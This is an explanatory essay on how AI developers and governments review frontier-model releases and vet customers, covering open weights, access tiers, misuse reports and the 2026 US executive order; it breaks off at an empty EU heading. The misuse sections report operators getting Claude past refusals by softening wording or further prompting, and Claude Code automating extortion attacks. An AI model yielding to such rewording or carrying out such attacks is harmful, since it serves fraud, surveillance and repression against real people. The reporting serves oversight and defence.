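# Keeping powerful AI from organised crime, unscrupulous firms and authoritarian governments through deployment review

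## What deployment review is and whom it is meant to keep out

Deployment review is how a developer (the company that trains an AI model) or a government decides whether the model should become available, in what form and to whom. Review continues after release, because the reviewer may later restrict or end a customer's access. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make these models valuable to companies and universities also seem to make them dangerous in the wrong hands. A developer can rarely remove the harmful skill and keep the useful one, so a reviewer has to decide which people and organisations to trust with both.

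Reviewers worry most about organised criminals, businesses that cheat or exploit people for profit, and governments that use technology to watch and silence their own populations. These groups conceal different things, so a method that exposes one may not expose another. But before any method can help, the developer must be able to refuse anyone access, which depends on where the model runs.

### Hosted access and open weights

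Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Anyone who has the file of weights and suitable computers can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own computers and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. This is called hosted access, and it lets the developer log, limit and cut off use of the model. A developer can also publish the file, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, alter and run.

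The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use to full publication of weights, training data and code. At three of these levels, the provider keeps the weights but lets customers use the model through an application such as a chatbot, through an interface for their own software (an API), or through an interface that also lets them train the model further.

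The provider has control because each request comes through an account it agreed to open and goes to its computers. It can record the request, screen it and count it against a quota before the model answers, and it can screen the answer too. If the requests form a suspicious pattern, the provider can close the account. If the model proves more dangerous than anyone expected, the provider can change it or switch it off for everybody.

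Publishing the weights removes all of these steps. Requests stay on the user's own machine, so the developer has no account to close and no log to read. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that an open release reaches every type of actor at once, with no way to admit some and exclude others. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights. The developer also cannot recall the file. Sites that host models can take a copy down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined group can find another copy or keep its own. A capable team can also strip out the safeguards once and pass the altered model to people who lack the skill to do it themselves. However, Tse and colleagues note that the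 largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. On that reasoning, a security ministry gains more from such a release than a small gang of fraudsters does.

Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can inspect the model, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and communities can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

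Hosted access also has gaps. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Even without the weights, a customer may copy part of a stronger model's capability by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The developer also may not know who is using the model. An intermediary (a reseller, a cloud platform, or a router or gateway that forwards requests to models) often gives other users access, and the developer may then see only the intermediary's account.

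A developer that plans to publish its model's weights can still hold a review beforehand. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, so it could have stopped at any point before then.

### What a review can decide

The most permissive outcome is general release, in which anyone may use the model, either through hosted access or by downloading it. For open weights, Tse and colleagues require that the risk stay broadly acceptable even after someone has deliberately removed the model's safeguards.

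A reviewer who finds that too risky can choose release with safeguards. The public still gets the model, but the developer trains it to decline certain requests and adds classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag or block requests and answers that seem dangerous. Some users get past safeguards with prompts known as jailbreaks, so the effectiveness of this option depends on how well the safeguards resist them.

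A developer can go further by releasing a model to vetted customers through access tiers, which are levels of capability or permissiveness open only to customers who have passed a given level of checking. The same underlying model can be released both ways. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one model sold under two names. Fable 5.2 is on general release, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that have passed one of two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on some of Anthropic's ordinary models, so a tier need not be a separate product.

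The reviewer may also decide against any release. Tse and colleagues would suspend publication of any model that crosses a preset threshold in a field such as biological or cyber attack, pending a new evaluation. In practice, refusing release can resemble limiting access to vetted users. For example, Anthropic judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, too capable for general availability, so it kept the model from the public and used it with partners for defensive work.

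A model can also be withdrawn after release. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them because a directive from the Trump administration blocked their use by foreign nationals (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic referred to the restrictions as export controls, which are laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. These laws can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, the release counts as a "deemed export". Anthropic could comply in days because both models ran as hosted services. If it had published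 the weights, it could not have stopped others from running their own copies.

### How the idea developed

An early public trial of deployment review involved GPT-2, a model that now looks weak. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model because it feared people would use it to fabricate news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version instead. In May it adopted what it called staged release, which meant releasing a family of models over time and pausing to study the effects of each. It released a version with 345 million parameters to the public and gave the two larger versions to selected partners in AI and security.

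OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model that November. Survey respondents had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next size down, and the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also learned from partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and it acknowledged that motivated actors could build such a model without its help. Staged release allowed nine months for study but did not screen users, so extremist groups could download the full model like anyone else once it was published.

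*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats a model as both information, in the form of a file that can be copied and shared, and a tool. A developer that shares the information must give away either too little for anyone to use the tool or enough for people to use it however they like. Withholding the larger versions of GPT-2 was a crude compromise, because the smaller ones were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use the tool while the developer keeps the information. It needs controls on who may use the model and for what, and further controls that stop users from modifying or copying the model to escape those limits. An early example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into generally safe ones, forbidden ones and ones it would judge case by case.

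One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that unrestricted release would not spread power evenly either, since those who already have legal authority, data and money would often gain most. Developers could also use structured access to deny AI to governments that want it for political repression. Shevlane's answer works less well in countries where citizens have reason to fear the government that sets the rules.

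In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) described misuse as a chain in which somebody acquires a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces a response from others. Restrictions at the start of the chain tend to obstruct honest users too, so Anderljung and Hazell would use them only where the potential harm is high, other remedies fall short and a targeted restriction is possible. Their proposed measures included checking users' identities and comparing users against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under US trade restrictions.

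Some leading developers now combine hosted access, classifiers and vetted tiers for their most capable models. Governments have also begun to take part in choosing customers. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default.

### Three applicants

Many of the terms used in customer checking come from banking. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, who owns it and whether serving it is legal. The beneficial owner is the person or body that ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the register lists someone else. End use means what the customer actually does with the model, which may differ from what it declares. Suppose three applicants ask a developer for the same access tier, which lets them process and answer very large volumes of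 messages in several languages.

The first application comes from a small translation agency that is a front for a fraud ring. The ring wants the model to write to its victims, and the director named on the form has no real part in the business. The declared purpose is ordinary, so a reviewer who accepts the name has no reason to object. A criminal group has to hide its identity above all, because a reviewer who finds out who the beneficial owner is can refuse at once.

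A consumer lender applies next. It has traded under its own name for ten years, with audited accounts and directors who are easy to trace. Its declared purpose is to improve customer service, but it plans to pick out customers whose messages show distress and press them into expensive loans. Even a thorough KYC check finds nothing wrong, because the lender has told the truth about who it is and lied only about its purpose. A reviewer can catch the lie only by questioning the declared purpose closely or, if the provider can see how the lender uses the model, by comparing that purpose with the end use after approval.

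The last applicant is an interior ministry, applying openly. It says it will search public posts for people who break a national law against insulting the head of state. It has given its real name and purpose, and the activity is lawful in its country. Monitoring would only confirm that the ministry does what it said it would do. A reviewer can refuse only by judging the purpose itself unacceptable, and cannot base that judgement on identity documents or usage logs. Anderljung and Hazell concede that "misuse" is a contentious and political concept, and they confine themselves to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. A reviewer facing the ministry has to decide whether this particular use counts as misuse, even though the ministry can cite a national law in its support.

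The ministry may not need to apply. If national law lets it compel companies to act for it, it can wait until a local telephone company has obtained the same access for honest reasons, then order that company to run the searches. The telephone company's application would have been truthful when the developer approved it, so the reviewer could have foreseen the problem only by examining the country's law as well as the customer.

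Real applicants will not always fit these types. A criminal group can own a lawful business, and a government can hide its identity behind a front company. The types are still useful because they show where extra effort is wasted. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, points out that customer checks take time and money and tie people's names to what may be very private conversations. A developer that responds to every failure by demanding more identity documents imposes these burdens on all its honest customers without getting any closer to stopping the lender or the ministry.

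## What criminals, firms and governments have done with AI

Most of what outsiders know about the misuse of frontier models comes from the companies that sell them. Developers investigate suspicious accounts, ban them and publish some of what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI issues shorter reports several times a year. A reviewer needs to know whether a check at sign-up could have kept these users out, or whether the signs of misuse appeared only later, in their requests to the model.

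### Organised crime

Language models are well suited to romance and investment scams, which need a lot of writing, often in languages the scammers speak badly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely originated in Cambodia and probably worked in or around Poipet, a city that public reporting has repeatedly linked to scam compounds. Its members used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts, translate their conversations with targets, and make images of forged passports and legal notices. Some built trust through romance before proposing a fake investment in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as police officers and demanded fines. The scammers' own messages suggest they reached hundreds of people and took thousands of dollars from some of them, although OpenAI could not verify the losses.

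OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to talk to their targets. It found records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations that mentioned detention and escape attempts. Criminal groups in the region recruit people with promises of ordinary jobs and then trap them, so some of the people who typed the messages may have been victims themselves. This limits what an identity check can do, because a worker in a compound could show a genuine passport and have no criminal record, and the reviewer would learn nothing about the people who run the compound.

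*ChatGPT accounts posing as law firms and attorneys banned by OpenAI* (Robbie, 2026) describes another group, also very likely in Cambodia, that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its members posed as law firms, real attorneys and US authorities, and steered victims into paying bogus fees. In both operations, swindlers used the model to help with work they already knew how to do. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about an earlier Cambodian network, which wanted to carry out its existing routines faster and with fewer errors.

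In August 2025, Anthropic published the case of a data thief who used Claude Code, its coding tool, to automate nearly every stage of attacks that targeted 17 organisations in healthcare, government and religion in one month. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the ransom notes, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). An extortionist's application for a coding tool need not look any different from those of the many programmers who sign up.

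Some attackers use stolen access to AI instead of applying for their own. In 2026 Anthropic disrupted several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. During their break-ins they stole API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software to the provider. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records listed this activity under the key's owner, an honest company that would have passed any customer check. The provider's best chance of detecting the attackers was to notice a change in how an established account was being used.

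One affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and extracting data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Intruders at a technology provider took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had identified through automated safeguards and its own investigators. About two-thirds had used AI to make malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). All 832 had passed whatever checks they met at sign-up. Anthropic concluded that dangerous attackers now differ from minor ones in how well they organise AI systems to work together, rather than in technical skill. A provider can observe this ability only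 after it has given them access.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, somebody used AI tools to break into several South Korean financial companies and steal customer data. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000 (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 people affected. Police opened an investigation covering seven firms, while Reuters counted at least nine banks among the targets (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). Nobody has confirmed how many of these companies the same attacker reached.

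The security company CrowdStrike traced the campaign in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left chat histories with AI models in open folders on servers used in the attacks. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The chats contained personal details of a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China, but a date of birth given elsewhere did not match that age, and CrowdStrike could not firmly connect the details to the attacker.

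The attacker used models from several developers. The main tool was ARTEX, free software from China that uses a language model to find and test security weaknesses, running on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 "through Claude Code sessions". Claude Code can evidently run other developers' models, so its use does not show that Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the work, and how far Claude contributed to the break-ins is unclear. Press accounts also report that the attacker asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data and had it draft a CV.

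Little would have changed if Anthropic had refused this person, because the main model came from another company and anyone can download ARTEX. The banks' defences mattered too. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports CrowdStrike's view that poor security let the attacker in.

### Firms that sell deception and surveillance

A gang and a crooked business can be hard to tell apart. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a China-based app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep talking after they used up a quota. The studio hired real people for the video calls and social media follows that made the apps look genuine. In some of the conversations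 Anthropic sampled, the persona carried on after users disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

Each conversation on its own looked like the role-play that lawful companion apps offer. None of the conversations showed the payments or the lie about human staff, so a classifier reading single messages had little to detect. A check on the studio's ownership could have stopped it, because Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but the studio avoided that check by using resellers and throwaway accounts.

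LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, sold influence to clients. It used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and promoted them through more than 250 fake commenting accounts. Some articles were new, and others were real journalists' stories rewritten with a political slant. LKM sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Anthropic noticed LKM's activity during wider investigations of influence operations, partly because on 11 September 2025 sites that claimed to be independent published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

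Few real people seem to have read anything LKM's network published. Anthropic placed the network in Category Two of the six-category Breakout Scale, which researchers use to grade influence operations. The lowest category means that content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider reach. Anthropic could not establish which clients had paid for the articles.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and controlled about a thousand fake accounts on X. One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account. The operators also fabricated dossiers about an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused some of this work, once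 after identifying a dossier as political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued.

Both companies could have passed an identity check under their own names. An advertising agency has an obvious reason to produce large amounts of text, and BBS passed its platform off as a defence against disinformation, which a reviewer might well have welcomed. Usage logs are more revealing, since a provider can look for repeated refusals followed by softer wording. But logs can also mislead. An operator in Kenya ran the same routine, in batches of 50 posts, for political messages and for retail brands. The political posts were deceptive mostly because they were made to look as if they came from unconnected citizens.

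Surveillance vendors pose another problem, because the company buying access to the model does not choose whom its customers will watch. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was being used to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The platform recorded users' locations, sorted users by their attitude to the Iranian government and produced briefings in formal Arabic, styled as government communications. Anthropic attributed the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting for it. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages of S2T's system had reached real targets.

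In this case, a background check at sign-up might have been enough. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had exposed an S2T surveillance product in February 2023, using a company brochure from leaked Colombian military files. A reviewer who searched for the company's name would have found that investigation, but only if the applicant had given the name, which a vendor with such a reputation has reason to withhold.

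### Governments

Unlike the interior ministry imagined in the previous section, the governments in the threat reports mostly did not apply openly, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve users in Russia, China or Iran. Officials and contractors there hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs) or bought access through resellers. A stricter identity check could therefore catch more state users than the ministry example suggests, since those who pretend to be somebody else face much the same difficulty as criminals.

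Of these uses, surveillance worries human rights groups most, and it often needs no advanced capability. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described an apparent surveillance operation of Chinese origin that used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American laboratory. A year later, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to The Star's *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

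Anthropic has since documented this kind of work in more detail. It linked one account to a municipal cyber police unit in China that used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A second user, connected with a police academy, asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that recommended measures such as coercive summonses and close monitoring for ten named private citizens. A third user, at a local state security bureau, asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

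Other operations had targets further abroad. One user compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians and Tibetan Buddhists, noting scandals and other leverage that officials could exploit. Another, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to draft and translate messages in Syrian dialect while trying to recruit people to inform on Uyghur units of the Syrian army. Claude declined requests for help with covert interrogation but helped with much of the rest.

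In Iran, two linked units used 16 accounts to build tools for a central system of files on citizens. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Claude refused the explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to write surveillance software. It is hard to tell from a request for a database or a browser extension whose data will be collected.

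The hardest of these cases to undo came from Mali. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards, and it can generate an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The subscriber removed the warrant requirement from the dossier component. An identity check would have shown a software consultant and no mention of a ministry. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept working because it runs on the intelligence service's own computers with local models. Once a customer has built a system that runs without the original model, withdrawing access stops only further development.

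Governments also use AI for covert influence. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, likely from China, whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese to generate posts in which they posed as Americans. The posts criticised data centres and other AI infrastructure in the United States. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two more operations. Iranian operators had placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under invented names. Russian operators had set up a sham research centre in Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

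The sham centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they did research in good faith and that much of what the centre published was their own work. If the centre had applied for an account through one of those employees, the employee would have answered the reviewer's questions honestly.

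Anthropic linked one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The most successful operations tended to use established media. For example, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic broadcast daily on a local FM station, which put it in Category Four.

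State hackers have gone furthest in letting AI models work alone. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a suspected state-sponsored campaign against about thirty targets, in which Claude Code carried out up to 90 per cent of the tactical steps. AI CERTs, an AI training provider, reported that some researchers urged caution because the account had little independent validation. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated use AI in this way. A Russian espionage group had set up AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, and had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

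A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations included two engineering undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group collected material that matched the priorities of Chinese state intelligence, but a reviewer who checked the two students' documents would have seen only that they studied engineering.

Other users sought help with weapons or with research that could be used to develop them. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods through Chinese intermediaries, probably for Russian government and defence customers, and to conceal the goods' destination. Anthropic notes that each of the manager's requests, such as a price enquiry or a supplier search, looked mundane.

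Reviewers face the same difficulty in biology, a more dangerous field. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute on how a mosquito-borne virus might spread more easily and escape immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not operate. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic later examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A reviewer who refused every such institution would have turned away mostly harmless work.

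### Limits of the evidence

A developer sees little beyond what happens on its own service. It may see someone write a thousand fake posts without learning whether anybody read them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one AI model. Some of it never involves a developer's service. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reports that the security company Genians found that Kimsuky, a hacking group backed by the North Korean state, runs language models offline for attacks on cryptocurrency and finance firms.

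Another gap is the making of sexual images without consent, which is not among the seven areas of harm into which Anthropic sorts its cases. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic is badly placed to observe the firms that sell tools for this. No developer can see what a firm does with an open-weight image generator that it runs on its own computers.

Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so nobody can use them to estimate how common each kind of offender is. The companies also have a commercial interest, since a report that ends in a ban advertises their safeguards. Anthropic reports that none of the misuse involved its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation. Stronger safeguards may be the reason, but there was also less opportunity for misuse, because Fable 5 appeared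 only near the end of the period and few customers could use Mythos.

Confidence in attribution varies by case. Anthropic has high confidence that United Arab Emirates officials were behind the influence operation described above, but only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security ran the recruitment effort in Syria. Figures can also be unreliable. The Malaysian platform's view counts, which were in the millions, came from the operators' own dashboard. Reviewers should check the stated confidence before barring a company or country based on such a report.

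The most serious problem is that careless offenders are easier to find. The Iranian propagandists disguised their location but repeatedly named their institutions in conversation with Claude. The attacker in South Korea left chat logs in open folders. In other cases, Anthropic needed a tip from outside. OpenAI alerted it to the Kenyan operation, and the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to the one in the Central African Republic. Offenders who say little to the model and attract no outside attention are probably under-represented in the reports, so a reviewer who learns only from published cases will be best prepared for careless offenders.

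## Who carries out the review and with what legal power

In nearly every case of misuse described so far, the developer investigated the account and closed it on its own authority. But in June 2026 the US government began to take part in release decisions. The European Union has legal powers to examine models, and members of Congress have proposed laws that would let officials block dangerous ones. These arrangements differ in who decides, whether the criteria are public, what the reviewer can refuse and where a company can appeal. Most of them assess only the model, so an official can judge it safe enough to release without learning anything about the fraud ring, lender or ministry that will ask to use it.

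### Developers' own review

A developer tests its model before release under a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

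OpenAI, for example, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under its Preparedness Framework, which has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI concluded that it was below the threshold. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) nevertheless acknowledges that thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gives this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. The framework therefore left much to judgement, and OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself.

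After release, the developer reviews customers under its terms of service, the contract that each customer accepts. It can close an account on suspicion, without proving anything to a court, and it can refuse a customer whose intended use needs no dangerous capability. Once something has triggered a flag, OpenAI's reviewers can also look across many of an account's conversations, which gives them a better chance of spotting a business like the dating-app studio, whose individual messages looked harmless. However, a ban applies only to the developer's own service, so the banned customer may move to a competitor. An honest customer banned by mistake can usually appeal only to the company that made the mistake.

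The White House has tried to strengthen this self-regulation. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which relies on independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor could at least tell outsiders whether a developer follows its own rules. But the commitments with deadlines concern models and internal controls, so they do little to settle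 which customers a developer should accept.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

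The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and the two sides then choose those partners together. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

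The order gives the government no formal power to refuse anything. Under section 3(c), it cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. Under section 5(c), it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer or would-be partner that loses out cannot base a lawsuit on it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have gone further, because mandatory permits would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one. However, the order may make such a law easier to apply later. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory regime would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, which the NSA's threshold is meant to provide.

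The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). By mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, in *The Many Open Questions*).

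The order's threshold also measures only cyber capability, which makes sense for the extortionists and state hackers who used AI to break into networks. But a model well below the NSA's threshold could still be useful to the Cambodian scammers, the French agency or the consultant in Mali, who needed only ordinary help with writing, translation or programming.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government had more influence over release than the order suggests. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 in June, before the framework existed. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for about 20 partners on 26 June.

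Accounts of how officials vetted these partners differ in emphasis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites reporting by The Information. Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, by the company's description, OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. None of these accounts mentions a customer officials rejected, so it is hard to tell how strict the vetting was.

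It was also unclear which officials had to agree. The plan for a phased release came out of talks with two White House offices, those for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. After OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies.

OpenAI objected that the process kept its best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as a short-term step because it thought this was the surest way to get a wide release within weeks. It said it was working with the administration on a process that companies could reuse.

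The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 during the preview. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, and Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported on 8 July that the department had then cleared the model for wide release. OpenAI opened it to the public the next day (Quartz, 2026), ending a 13-day preview.

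OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but the Commerce Department had issued an export-control order against Anthropic only two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto, involuntary licensing regime. Because OpenAI cooperated, it remains unclear whether the government could lawfully have stopped the launch.

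For two weeks, the US government helped to decide which customers could use a frontier model. Officials may sometimes be better placed than a developer to do this, since intelligence agencies may know that a company is a front for a foreign state or a criminal group. But the preview made little use of that advantage. It admitted about 20 organisations and shut out everyone else, honest or not, with no published way to qualify. The government's vetting ended with the preview, leaving OpenAI to decide which accounts to accept or ban. Like the staged release of GPT-2, the preview gave time to study the model but no lasting protection against particular users.

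### RUSI's criticism of case-by-case access

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for releasing a powerful model in stages and for giving vetted experts more access than the public. It criticises how companies and governments make these decisions. Each developer has invented its own access tiers, and some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received. The US government has added its own request, based on a threshold that no outsider can see. "Trusted partner" does not describe any technical level of access, so officials can use it as a political label.

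RUSI fears that standards will fragment as a result, and that governments will capture the developers. A company that negotiates alone with its government has little leverage, especially if the two are in dispute, as Anthropic and the Pentagon were. The company may also want to be a trusted partner, because that can help it win contracts and keep competitors out. Officials can then shape what the company sells and to whom. RUSI argues that a shared standard would give companies a stronger basis for resisting this pressure, though it would not remove it.

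Customers outside the United States have another worry, because the order against Anthropic showed that they can lose access to a model overnight. RUSI expects some countries to respond by building their own models or relying more on open-weight ones. If they do, the developer's review would no longer cover many legitimate users, or any criminals and security services that move with them.

RUSI wants governments and developers to publish what triggers a review and what an organisation must do to become trusted, and to agree formal standards later. The government has a fair reason to keep part of the test secret, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to score just below the threshold. But officials could still publish who decides, how long a decision may take, what kinds of evidence count and how to appeal without revealing the tasks.

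### The European Union's powers

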